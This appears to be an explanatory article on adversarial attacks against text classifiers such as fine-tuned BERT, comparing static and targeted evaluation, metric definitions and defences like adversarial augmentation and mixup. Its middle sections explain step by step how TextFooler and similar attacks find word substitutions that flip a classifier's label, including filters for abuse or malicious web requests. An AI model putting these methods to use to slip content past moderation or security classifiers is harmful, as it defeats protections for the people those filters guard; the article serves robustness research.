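# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of text classifiers: static attacks, targeted attacks and after-attack accuracy

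## How text classifiers are attacked and how the damage is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, toxic or harmless for a comment, or one of four subjects for a news story. Recommendation sites use classifiers to sort customer reviews, and discussion sites use them to find abuse. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes both uses as security-sensitive, since some people gain by getting a text past the filter. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. A common method is to take BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task.

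Many text classifiers that do well on ordinary test texts do badly on the same texts after someone replaces a few words with near-synonyms. An adversarial example is a text altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples, and the victim model is the classifier that the attack queries during its search. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to label texts correctly despite such alterations. Papers usually report it as the percentage of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. This percentage depends on the model, the attack, the limits on rewording and, less obviously, whether the attack searched against the model under test or against some other model.

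### Why a small rewording can change the label

An attack on an image classifier can change pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice, but any change to a text is visible. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on natural language processing (NLP) models, describes two alternatives to invisible changes. Some attacks add typing errors to keep the text visually similar to the original, and others paraphrase it to keep the meaning similar.

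A paraphrase that changes only one word can flip a classifier's label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library of that name, gives the example of a BERT-based sentiment classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", it labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

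Part of the explanation is that a classifier's prediction can depend mostly on a few words. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, tested this by changing the same share of words in two ways, choosing either the words that most influenced the model or words at random. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% when the words were chosen at random and to 11.5% when they were chosen by influence. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, it fell from 94.2% to 80.8% and 12.5%, respectively. Changing words at random therefore does only moderate harm, and most of the damage comes from changing a few influential words, which an attack has to find.

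In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) drew a similar conclusion from long texts. On IMDB, a set of film reviews averaging 215 words, their attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by replacing an average of 4.4% of the words. They infer that the model, unlike people, tends to judge a long review by only a few of its words.

Misspellings work differently. A word-level classifier has a finite dictionary and represents every string outside it by the same "unknown" vector. As Li, Ji and colleagues explain, writing "folish" for "foolish" therefore hides the word from the model, while a human reader still understands it easily. BERT splits rare words into fragments instead, so a typo distorts the word without erasing it.

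### A word-substitution attack, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, is a useful example because several other attacks follow the same plan. It treats the target model as a black box. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can submit any text and get back the predicted label and confidence scores. A white-box attacker, who also had access to the model's internals, could compute directly which words matter.

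In this example, the victim classifier correctly labels a sentence from the MR reviews as negative, with a score of 0.95: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The sentence and its final rewording come from Jin and colleagues, but the scores are invented to show how the attack works.

The attack first ranks the words. It deletes them one at a time, queries the model with what remains, and records how far the score of the correct label drops. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of word w is

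I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's score for Y. If deleting "contrived" takes the score from 0.95 to 0.60, the word has importance 0.35. If deleting "characters" takes it to 0.94, that word has importance 0.01. When a deletion flips the label by itself, the formula adds the rise in the score of the new label, which pushes such words towards the top. The attack then sorts the list and strikes out stop words such as "the", whose replacement would wreck the grammar.

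Next, TextFooler lists substitutes for the top word, here "contrived". It looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps only words that are the same part of speech as the original and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.7 (cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, and 1 means the same direction). It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the new sentence with the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Candidates that fall below a preset similarity are dropped.

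The attack now queries the victim with each remaining version. Suppose "engineered" lowers the score for negative to 0.70 and "artificial" lowers it to 0.78. Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "engineered", which lowers the score more, and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The attack repeats this until a candidate flips the label. If several candidates do, it chooses the one that leaves the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it runs out of words first, it reports failure. In the published example, it ended with "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." Three of the twelve words differ from the original. The attacked model, a recurrent neural network, changed its label from negative to positive, although the sentence is still clearly negative.

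Ranking the words in this sentence takes 13 queries, one for the original and one for each deletion, and each word the attack then tries to replace requires up to 50 more. Across the MR sample, TextFooler used an average of 126 queries per text against this network. It changed 14.9% of the words and cut accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%.

The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses a replacement for one word at a time and never revisits a choice. Leaving out "the", "in", "are" and "from", the example has eight replaceable words. With 50 candidates for each, plus the option of leaving the word alone, there are 51⁸ or about 46 trillion possible rewordings before the filters apply, and TextFooler examines at most 400 of them. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no successful rewording exists. Accuracy after a greedy attack can be higher than the model's accuracy against the best rewording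 that the same limits allow, but never lower.

A flipped prediction also doesn't prove that the rewording left the correct label unchanged. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and reworded MR sentences, the labels agreed in 92% of cases. The rewording may have changed the sentiment in some of the other 8%, but those cases still count as successful attacks.

### Other attacks and the main defences

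Morris, Lifland and colleagues describe any attack as a combination of a goal, a set of constraints on how the text may change, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. In their catalogue of sixteen attacks, four that recur in robustness papers (TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger and BERT-Attack) all use a greedy search over ranked words. They differ mainly in where the replacements come from and how strictly they filter them.

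*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS. This attack replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and swaps names of people or places for others of the same type. It decides which words to replace first by combining the drop in the classifier's score when a word is replaced with "unknown" and the drop when it is replaced with its best substitute. TextBugger tries five changes to each important word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with a lookalike such as "0" for "o", and substituting a related word. It keeps the change that lowers the classifier's score most.

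BERT-Attack uses BERT in its original form, as a model that predicts words from context, to generate replacements that suit the surrounding sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues report that on AG News it reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% with 357.

These attacks are still in use. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a classifier for detecting malicious web requests, tests it with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and three other attacks, and reports post-attack accuracies between 63.23% and 83.92%. It also states that these measurements do not guarantee that a reworded request is still valid web traffic, or still harmful. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that synonym substitution has also been used to attack ranking models, which order search results rather than label texts.

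*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) divides defences into empirical methods, which do better in tests but carry no guarantee, and certified methods, which come with a proof. Among the empirical methods, gradient-based adversarial training adds small disturbances to the word vectors during training, in the direction that most increases the model's error, while region-based training covers the whole area spanned by a word and its synonyms. Certified methods either compute, layer by layer, the range of outputs that permitted substitutions could produce (interval bound propagation), or classify many randomly altered copies of a text and derive a guarantee from the statistics (randomised smoothing). *S-GBT* (2026) is a more recent certified defence against word substitution. Detection methods try to recognise manipulated texts; *RTD-Guard* (2026), for example, looks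 for replaced words. Spelling correction repairs typing errors before the text reaches the classifier.

The simplest empirical defence is adversarial data augmentation. The defender runs an attack on the training texts, gives each adversarial example the label of its original, and retrains the model with these examples added. This is easy to do with any model and any attack, but a few thousand added examples cover only a tiny fraction of the trillions of possible rewordings per sentence. In a small trial, Jin and colleagues augmented BERT's training data and then attacked the retrained model with TextFooler. Accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR, but the model still misclassified about four in five texts.

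### Static and targeted evaluation

In that trial, Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler again on the retrained model. Reusing the adversarial examples that had fooled the original BERT would have been a different test.

The difference arises because these attacks use the victim's scores throughout the search to order the words, choose which substitute to keep and decide when to stop. They stop once the label flips, whether the victim's confidence in the wrong label is high or low. In two news items that Ren and colleagues print, that confidence was about 87% in one and only 34% in the other. A second model with slightly different scores might well classify the 34% case correctly. The attacks are not designed to produce examples that transfer, meaning that they also fool models other than the original victim.

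In static evaluation, researchers create adversarial examples once, by attacking one or more fixed victim models, and test every model on the same texts. In targeted evaluation, they run the attack again on each model they test, so the texts are fitted to that model's weaknesses. The names come from *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020); some papers use "dynamic" instead of "targeted".

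A static score measures robustness to an attacker who prepares texts against one classifier and sends them to another, while a targeted score measures robustness to one who can query the deployed classifier and adjust the text until it gets through. A defence that does well only on the static score may have changed which rewordings fool the classifier without making such rewordings any harder to find.

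An obvious reason to prefer the static protocol is that it takes fewer queries. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, so attacking 1,000 reviews takes about 1.1 million. A targeted comparison of twelve models would need about 13.6 million, and more if the defences prolong the search. A static comparison needs the 1.1 million queries once, then only 1,000 classifications for each further model. Si and colleagues, who recommend targeted evaluation, found it too slow to attack all 25,000 IMDB test reviews and used a subset of 488.

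The word "targeted" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) follows common usage in calling an attack targeted if it tries to induce one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. To avoid confusion, the first kind can be called class-targeted. A class-targeted attack might try to make a classifier label a sports report as business news. Either kind can produce examples for testing one model or many. Targeted evaluation normally uses attacks that accept any wrong label, such as TextFooler, and one could build a static test set with a class-targeted attack. The distinction between class-targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when a task has only two labels, because there is only one wrong label.

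### The measures and their denominators

Let N be the number of test texts, C the number the model classifies correctly before the attack, and S the number of those C texts that the model misclassifies after the attack. Three of the usual measures can be calculated from these counts.

- Clean accuracy is C / N, the share of unaltered texts that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate is S / C, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns.
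- After-attack accuracy is (C − S) / N, the share of all texts that the model got right at first and still gets right after the attack. Papers also call it post-attack accuracy, accuracy under attack or robust accuracy.

Since (C − S) / N is the same as (C / N) × (1 − S / C), the three obey an identity:

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Li, Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT with TextFooler on 1,000 AG News texts. Their figures are consistent with BERT classifying 936 texts correctly before the attack and the attack flipping 745 of them, leaving 191 correct. After-attack accuracy is then 191 / 1,000, or 19.1%, and the attack success rate is 745 / 936, or 79.6%. These values satisfy the identity, since 0.936 × (1 − 0.796) gives 0.191.

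The number 936 is a reconstruction, because they measured the 94.5% clean accuracy in their table on the full test set, while the attack figures come from the sample of 1,000. Putting 94.5% into the identity yields 19.3% instead of 19.1%, because the identity holds only if all three numbers describe the same texts. The discrepancy is harmless. The figures 19.1% and 79.6% imply that the model classified between 934 and 938 texts in the sample correctly, and 936 is the middle of that range.

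Dividing the 745 flipped texts by all 1,000 creates a more serious discrepancy. The attack success rate is then 74.5%, five points lower for the same model, attack and outcome. Both conventions are in use. The TextAttack library skips texts that the model already misclassifies and leaves them out of the denominator. The evaluation code of OpenAttack, another open-source library, divides by every text passed to it, so the result depends on whether the user removed the misclassified texts beforehand. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) gives both definitions, one in a formula near the start and the other in the list of metrics. Its BERT result follows the second, which counts only texts the model classified correctly before the attack.

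| Source of the counts | Texts | Correct before attack | Flipped | Success rate over correct texts | Success rate over all texts | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and colleagues, BERT on AG News (936 reconstructed) | 1,000 | 936 | 745 | 79.6% | 74.5% | 19.1% |
| TextAttack documentation, recurrent network on film reviews | 200 | 157 | 128 | 81.5% | 64.0% | 14.5% |
| Gidatkar and colleagues, BERT on film reviews | 100 | 48 | 45 | 93.75% | 45.0% | 3.0% |

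The gap between the two success rates grows as clean accuracy falls. In the last row, the model classified fewer than half the texts correctly before the attack, so dividing by all texts makes a nearly complete collapse look moderate. After-attack accuracy is less likely to cause this confusion because it is always calculated over the whole test set.

When a paper defines its success rate vaguely, the accuracies before and after the attack can often show which convention it used. Jin and colleagues define the rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which could mean all texts or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. They report 99.7% for a recurrent network whose accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Dividing by the correctly classified texts gives 1 − 0.3 / 89.8, or 99.7%, while dividing by all texts would give 89.5%, so they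 evidently counted only the texts the model had got right.

Even with a settled denominator, attack success rate and after-attack accuracy can rank two models differently. In Li, Xu and colleagues' results for TextFooler on AG News, the region-based defence DNE has higher after-attack accuracy than ASCC, another region-based defence (28.7% against 28.2%), but the attack also succeeds slightly more often against DNE (69.8% against 69.6%). This is because ASCC makes more mistakes on unaltered text, which lower its after-attack accuracy but are excluded from its attack success rate. Differences this small mean little, but a defence that gave up a lot of clean accuracy could look much better on one measure than on the other.

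Two further measures describe the attacker's effort. The query count is the average number of times the attack queries the victim model for one text, and a higher count suggests a model that is harder to break. This average, too, can cover all attacked texts or only those where the attack succeeded. Failed attacks tend to use more queries because they try every eligible word before stopping, so excluding them makes a robust model look easier to attack than it is. Gidatkar and colleagues' pseudocode records queries for successful attacks only, but they also report an average of 240 queries for a run in which no attack succeeded, so that figure must include failures. Many evaluations also set a query budget, a maximum number of queries per text, which the average cannot exceed however robust the model is.

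The word modification rate is the share of words that the attack changed, counted as the positions at which the original and altered texts differ. The example sentence has a rate of 3 / 12, or 25%. Si and colleagues read a higher rate as a sign of robustness, because the attack had to change more words to succeed. Ren and colleagues divide all substituted words by all words in the original texts, while others compute a rate for each text and then take the mean. Suppose an attack changes 3 words in a 10-word text and 6 words in a 200-word text. The mean of the two rates is 16.5%, but the pooled rate is 9 / 210, or 4.3%. The two methods can therefore give very different results for the same attack when a test set mixes short and long texts.

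### Two ways to build a static test set

Under targeted evaluation, the denominator of after-attack accuracy is the test set. Under static evaluation, the denominator depends on which texts the researchers kept when they built the adversarial set, and they have two options.

Researchers building a static set can keep the whole test set, replacing each text that the attack flipped with its adversarial version. The other texts stay as they were, including those on which the attack failed and those that the victim had misclassified from the start. Morris, Lifland and colleagues define after-attack accuracy the same way in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, as accuracy once all successful alterations are in place. In the AG News case above, such a set has 1,000 texts and the victim scores 19.1% on it, the same as its targeted score. Si and colleagues must have built their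 static sets this way, because on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the BERT model that served as victim for PWWS has the same accuracy, 19.17%, under both the static and targeted protocols.

They can instead keep only the 745 texts that fooled the victim, on which its accuracy is zero by construction. Jin and colleagues did this when they studied transfer. They collected the IMDB texts on which the attack had fooled one model and tested two other models on them. Of the texts that had fooled BERT, a convolutional network classified 84.1% correctly and a recurrent network 85.1%. Their table leaves blank the cells where a model would be tested on its own adversarial examples, because the only possible entry is zero.

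Scores from the two kinds of set are not comparable, even when the models and adversarial examples are the same. Suppose a second model correctly classifies 447 of the 745 successful adversarial examples, 182 of the 191 texts that resisted the attack, and 20 of the 64 that the victim had misclassified before the attack. It scores 60.0% on the successes-only set, 60 points above the victim, and 64.9% (649 / 1,000) on the whole set, 45.8 points above the victim.

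The strength of the attack also affects the two sets differently. A weak attack leaves most texts in a whole-set test unaltered, which moves every model's score towards its clean accuracy. A successes-only set contains no unaltered texts, but a weak attack makes it small and limits it to texts on which the victim was already vulnerable. Because the victim misclassifies every text in a successes-only set by construction, ranking it against other models on that set guarantees that it comes last.

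## The reseeding experiment: one model, two protocols, opposite results

A static test set puts the victim model at a disadvantage even when it keeps every test text, because every adversarial example in it comes from a search for that model's mistakes. The victim does not necessarily rank last, however. To measure the disadvantage, Si and colleagues retrained the same classifier, changing only the random seed, and scored the original and retrained models under both protocols. The retrained models looked far more robust than the original under static evaluation but were about as fragile under targeted evaluation. The comparison takes up one table in a short paper, mainly about a new defence, that was first posted on 31 December 2020 and published in August 2021.

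### Papers that did not state their protocol

Before the experiment, Si and colleagues sorted earlier work by protocol. Their lists are examples and do not aim to be complete.

- Static: Ren and colleagues, on PWWS; Tan and colleagues (2020), on changed word endings; Yin and colleagues (2020), on grammatical errors; Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2020), on controlled generation of adversarial texts; Zou and colleagues (2020), on machine translation; and Boxin Wang and colleagues (2021), who proposed the defence InfoBERT.
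- Targeted: Huang and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2019), both on certified defences; Zhang and colleagues (2020), on fluent adversarial examples; Li, Ma and colleagues, on BERT-Attack; Zang and colleagues (2020), on attack as a search problem; Zheng and colleagues (2020), on programs that parse sentences; and Li and Qiu (2021), on a form of gradient-based adversarial training.

Both lists include attacks and defences, so the type of paper does not indicate which protocol it used. Some papers did not make their protocol clear, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out. Si and colleagues blame this omission for confusion and even conflicting conclusions in the field.

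The BERT-Attack paper leaves its protocol ambiguous. Li, Ma and colleagues retrained a classifier on adversarial examples and then tested it on "the test set used before". This could mean the same original texts, attacked again, or the adversarial versions from the earlier attack. They add that the attack became more difficult, which suggests a fresh attack, and Si and colleagues list the paper as targeted. A single sentence can prevent this ambiguity. *SHIELD* (2020), which presents a defence against black-box attacks, for example, specifies a new set of adversarial examples for every pair of attack and target model. With 14 attacks, three data sets and four base architectures, that came to 168 sets.

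### The same training with a new seed

Fine-tuning depends on random numbers, which are fixed by the seed. They typically set the starting values of the newly added output layer, the order of the training examples, and which units the training procedure switches off at each step. Changing the seed usually produces a model with nearly the same accuracy but somewhat different weights, and it would not count as a defense against attacks.

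Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a BERT variant pretrained for longer on more text, on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. For testing, they used all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences and a subset of 488 IMDB reviews. They attacked each fine-tuned model with PWWS and TextFooler, and kept the resulting texts as static test sets. They then fine-tuned each model twice more, changing only the seed. They tested each reseeded model on the static texts generated by attacking the corresponding original model, and also attacked it afresh. All figures below are accuracies in per cent.

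| Data set | Model | Attack | Victim, either protocol | Two reseeded models, static | Same two models, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | PWWS | 19.17 | 44.98 and 45.63 | 18.73 and 20.26 |
| SST-2 | BERT | TextFooler | 5.66 | 45.36 and 45.80 | 3.46 and 2.97 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | PWWS | 25.48 | 50.47 and 50.69 | 31.03 and 32.13 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 3.29 | 41.63 and 40.91 | 5.82 and 9.34 |
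| IMDB | BERT | PWWS | 23.36 | 69.88 and 65.78 | 25.61 and 30.12 |
| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 3.48 | 76.64 and 76.23 | 1.64 and 2.46 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | PWWS | 15.98 | 65.57 and 73.36 | 27.46 and 17.21 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 1.84 | 77.46 and 76.64 | 3.48 and 2.87 |

In all sixteen comparisons, the reseeded model scores higher than the victim on the static test, by between 25.0 and 75.6 points. On the targeted test, its score differs from the victim's by between −2.7 and +11.5 points. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the first reseeded model scores 73 points above the victim on the static test but almost two points below it on the targeted test. The two models have nearly equal accuracy on unaltered reviews, at 97.34% for the victim and 96.72% for the reseeded model.

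The gap between the copy's static score of 76.64% and its targeted score of 1.64% is far too large to be due to chance, even with a sample of only 488 reviews. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n texts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.9 points for the static score and 0.6 points for the targeted score. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.0 points. Because they come from the same reviews, the exact value depends on how far the correct answers overlap, but it can't exceed 2.1 points. The observed difference is 75.0 points, more than 35 standard errors. The model labelled 374 reviews correctly under the static attack and only 8 under the targeted attack, so on at least 366 reviews it withstood the victim's adversarial version but failed on the version fitted to itself.

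The published percentages imply that roughly 21% to 25% of TextFooler's adversarial IMDB examples also fooled the first reseeded BERT. The victim classified 475 reviews correctly before the attack and 17 afterwards, so the attack produced 458 adversarial examples and left 30 reviews unaltered. The reseeded BERT made 114 errors on the resulting set. It makes 16 errors on the entire unaltered test set, so at most 16 of the 114 can be on the 30 unaltered reviews. The other 98 to 114 errors must therefore be on adversarial examples.

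The same calculation for SST-2 gives 53% to 63%. The static protocol therefore distorted the scores on long reviews more than on single sentences. This is probably because a long review contains many words that support the right label, so a model with slightly different weights can still use the ones the attack did not change. A sentence of twenty words has fewer supporting words.

### Why the examples fail against a near-copy

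TextFooler stops as soon as the victim's label flips. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) saw the effect of this rule when they tested how well adversarial reviews transfer to BERT. They attacked three smaller sentiment classifiers and passed the results of the three best attacks to a fine-tuned BERT. TextFooler was generally the best of the attacks they examined on similarity, fluency and preserved sentiment combined, but its examples did the least damage to BERT. They found that TextFooler replaces as few words as possible and moves a text just across the victim's decision boundary, where the scores for the two labels are very close, so a small shift of the boundary is enough to put the text back on the correct side.

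Anyone building a static set therefore faces a trade-off. An attack that changes the text only slightly is more likely to preserve the meaning, but its examples are less likely to fool another model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, TYC, the attack whose examples transferred best, did poorly on fluency and on preserving content.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) also used retraining with a new seed as a control in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, an independent study that compared 63 models. For each target model, they trained two instances that differed only in their random starting values, attacked one, and tested the adversarial examples on the other. The share that succeeded is the base transferability rate. They subtract it from the rates for other pairs of models because some models are easier to fool, whichever model the examples come from.

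Their illustration shows why. Suppose examples from model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If the base rate is 90% for A and 60% for B, C's examples fall 20 points short of the base rate for A but only 10 points short for B, even though they fool A more often.

With PWWS on AG News, the average distance from the base rate was 28.6 points when the source and target models split text into different units (such as words and characters), 19.7 when their architectures differed, 8.5 when their word vectors differed and 6.6 when their numbers of layers differed. A new seed is thus a mild change, and a model that differs from the victim in more than its seed will usually score even higher on the static set than a reseeded copy does. The size of this effect depends on the attack. With a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts instead of choosing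 one replacement word at a time, the same four distances were only 1.3 to 3.0 points.

Jin and colleagues tested transfer on IMDB using only the adversarial examples that had fooled the source model. Accuracy across the six pairings of different architectures ranged from 74.9% to 90.2%. On the equivalent measure, the reseeded BERT in Si and colleagues' experiment scored between 75% and 79%. The data and settings differ, but the reseeded BERT seems to have resisted the original BERT's adversarial examples about as well as a different architecture might.

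### Both scores are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy

When a model scores 76.64% under one protocol and 1.64% under the other, the two scores are not equally good measures of its robustness to an attacker who can query it.

Let P(x) be the set of permitted rewordings of a text x, meaning every version that the attack's rules allow, whichever classifier it happens to be attacking. P(x) includes x itself. A model g withstands the worst case on x only if it gives the correct label y to every member of P(x). Its worst-case accuracy over N test texts is

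R(g) = (1/N) × the number of texts x for which g(x′) = y for all x′ in P(x).

Computing R(g) directly would mean checking every permitted rewording, which is rarely feasible. An evaluation checks one member of P(x) for each text. In a static evaluation this is the version a_v(x) that the attack found against the victim v, and in a targeted evaluation it is the version a_g(x) that the attack found against g. If the attack found nothing, or the text was wrong from the start, it is simply x. The two scores are

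S(g) = (1/N) × the number of texts for which g(a_v(x)) = y,

T(g) = (1/N) × the number of texts for which g(a_g(x)) = y.

Take any text that counts towards R(g). The model labels all its permitted rewordings correctly, including a_v(x) and a_g(x), so the text counts towards S(g) and T(g) as well. Neither score can then be smaller than R(g):

R(g) ≤ S(g) and R(g) ≤ T(g), so R(g) ≤ min(S(g), T(g)).

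The lower score is closer to the true worst-case accuracy. For the reseeded BERT on IMDB, that accuracy is at most 1.64% under TextFooler's rules, and the static score overstates it by at least 75 points. Counting a text as correct only when the model classifies both attacked versions correctly could tighten the bound, since this combined score can't exceed either of the others.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made the general form of this argument for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define adversarial risk as the expected worst-case loss over inputs near the original. An attack finds at most that loss, so it gives a lower bound on risk, which is an upper bound on accuracy if the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. They call the difference between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to the attack. In these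 terms, the reseeded BERT is highly obscure to the static attack, although nobody designed it to be.

Some defences transform an input before passing it to the original classifier. If researchers test such a defence with adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, the defended model can look robust merely because its weaknesses differ from the original's. In one experiment, a defended image classifier lost almost no accuracy to this kind of transfer attack, but its true adversarial accuracy was 0%.

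The bound requires a static set that keeps all the test texts, and both attacks must follow the same rules so that P(x) is the same set in both formulas. It does not show whether those rules are sensible. If P(x) contains rewordings that change the correct label, a low R(g) does not show that the model is fragile.

The targeted score, T(g), is not guaranteed to be lower than the static score. TextFooler and PWWS are greedy, so a search against g can fail on a text even when the adversarial version made against the victim fools g. In Si and colleagues' table, the targeted score is lower in all sixteen cases. When it is higher, the most likely reason is that something about the model has disrupted the search.

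A low targeted score also leaves less room for error in the estimate of R(g) than a high one. A score of 1.64% can be off by at most 1.64 points, while a score of 50% can be off by up to 50, because a better search might still lower it.

### The handicap on the undefended baseline

Papers on defences usually measure how much a defended model d gains over the undefended model v. The adversarial examples are often made on v because it exists first and every later variant can be tested on the same texts. This choice affects the two models differently, because the examples are targeted at v and not at d.

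Since the victim has the same score under both protocols, S(v) = T(v), the gain that a static test reports splits into two parts:

S(d) − S(v) = [T(d) − T(v)] + [S(d) − T(d)].

The first bracket is the gain under targeted evaluation. The second is the amount by which the static test overstates the after-attack accuracy of d, and it has no counterpart for the victim v. For the first reseeded BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, the reported gain of 73.16 points consists of a targeted change of −1.84 and an overstatement of 75.00. Across the sixteen comparisons, all between undefended models, the overstatement ranges from 18.6 to 75.0 points. A defence that did nothing could therefore appear to improve after-attack accuracy by 70 points on IMDB if it were evaluated with the static protocol and compared with the victim.

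Adding a reseeded undefended model to the static comparison would expose much of the problem. If a defended BERT scored 60% on the static IMDB set under TextFooler, it would be far above the victim's 3.48% but below the roughly 76% that an undefended BERT with a new seed scores on the same texts. This control needs one more training run and no more attacks. It is incomplete because a defence may move a model further from the victim than a new seed does, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that greater distance alone can raise the static score. Another approach is to make the static set less specific to one victim, as the benchmark Adversarial GLUE does by filtering its examples for transfer between models.

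Readers can miss this handicap even when it is visible in the table. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) includes a test with adversarial texts made against an original model for Amazon reviews, so the attack success rate against that model is 100% by construction. Of the TextFooler texts, 33.48% also fooled the defended version, which varies its attention calculation from one query to the next, and 46.56% fooled a rival version that switches off units at random. These rates describe an attacker who has the original model but can't query the deployed one, and they allow a comparison of the two defences in that situation. They can't show how much either defence improves on the original. As a rough comparison, only 21% to 25% of the TextFooler examples in Si and colleagues' IMDB test fooled an undefended BERT trained with a new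 seed.

Similar unfairness arises when researchers use a model to select hard test questions without rewording them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a data set. AFLite trains many weak classifiers on the internal representations of one model, called the adversary, and deletes the examples that most of these classifiers get right. Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets with each of 18 adversary models, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples.

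Models fell several places in the ranking when the adversary shared their pretrained base, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. No model's rank improved. The tested models were fine-tuned separately from the ones that did the filtering, so the disadvantage also applied to other models built on the adversary's pretrained base. The order of the remaining models was unstable too. On the language-inference set MNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, and small differences could then reverse a ranking. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary model to measure the difficulty of a data set filtered this way.

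This suggests that static attack sets are more unfair to some models than to others. The victim model does worst, models with the same pretrained base may do somewhat better, and other kinds of model may do better still. A static set generated by attacking BERT could favour a RoBERTa-based defence over a BERT-based one for reasons unrelated to either defence.

### Adversarial data augmentation and the mixup defence

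Si and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa with adversarial data augmentation (ADA). They report that these models do well under static evaluation but still poorly under targeted evaluation, and conclude that conventional augmentation is ineffective against targeted attacks. They give no static scores for the augmented models, so the size of the gap is unknown. They do give targeted scores, which support a more qualified conclusion.

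The defence they propose, AMDA, adds a second kind of augmentation. (The paper's appendix uses the name MixADA, under which the method appears in a later comparison of defences by Li, Xu and colleagues.) AMDA fills in some of the space between training examples by mixup, which blends two examples and their labels:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution whose shape depends on a setting α. If λ is 0.7, x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, the model should assign the blend a 70% probability of being positive. Words can't be averaged, so AMDA blends the vectors the network computes at its 7th, 9th or 12th layer, chosen at random. One version, TMix, blends the vectors of all tokens (the words and word fragments the text is split into), while the other, SMix, blends only the vector that represents the whole text. Either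 example in a pair may be original or adversarial. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the augmented data plus a loss on the blends.

The table gives accuracy after targeted attacks, again in per cent. For SST-2 and IMDB, the undefended column shows the range over four training runs: the three from the reseeding experiment and a separate baseline run that Si and colleagues used to judge defences.

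| Data set | Model | Attack | Undefended | ADA | AMDA with TMix | AMDA with SMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | PWWS | 14.83 to 20.26 | 27.18 | 38.82 | 31.52 |
| SST-2 | BERT | TextFooler | 2.97 to 5.66 | 9.01 | 13.23 | 17.35 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | PWWS | 25.48 to 32.13 | 25.26 | 36.74 | 41.85 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 3.29 to 9.34 | 9.67 | 13.78 | 16.80 |
| IMDB | BERT | PWWS | 23.36 to 30.12 | 25.82 | 51.02 | 60.86 |
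| IMDB | BERT | TextFooler | 1.64 to 3.48 | 3.07 | 4.51 | 17.42 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | PWWS | 15.98 to 28.07 | 24.80 | 50.41 | 55.12 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | TextFooler | 1.84 to 6.35 | 12.50 | 51.84 | 49.18 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | PWWS | 47.50 (one run) | 66.97 | 69.74 | 70.00 |
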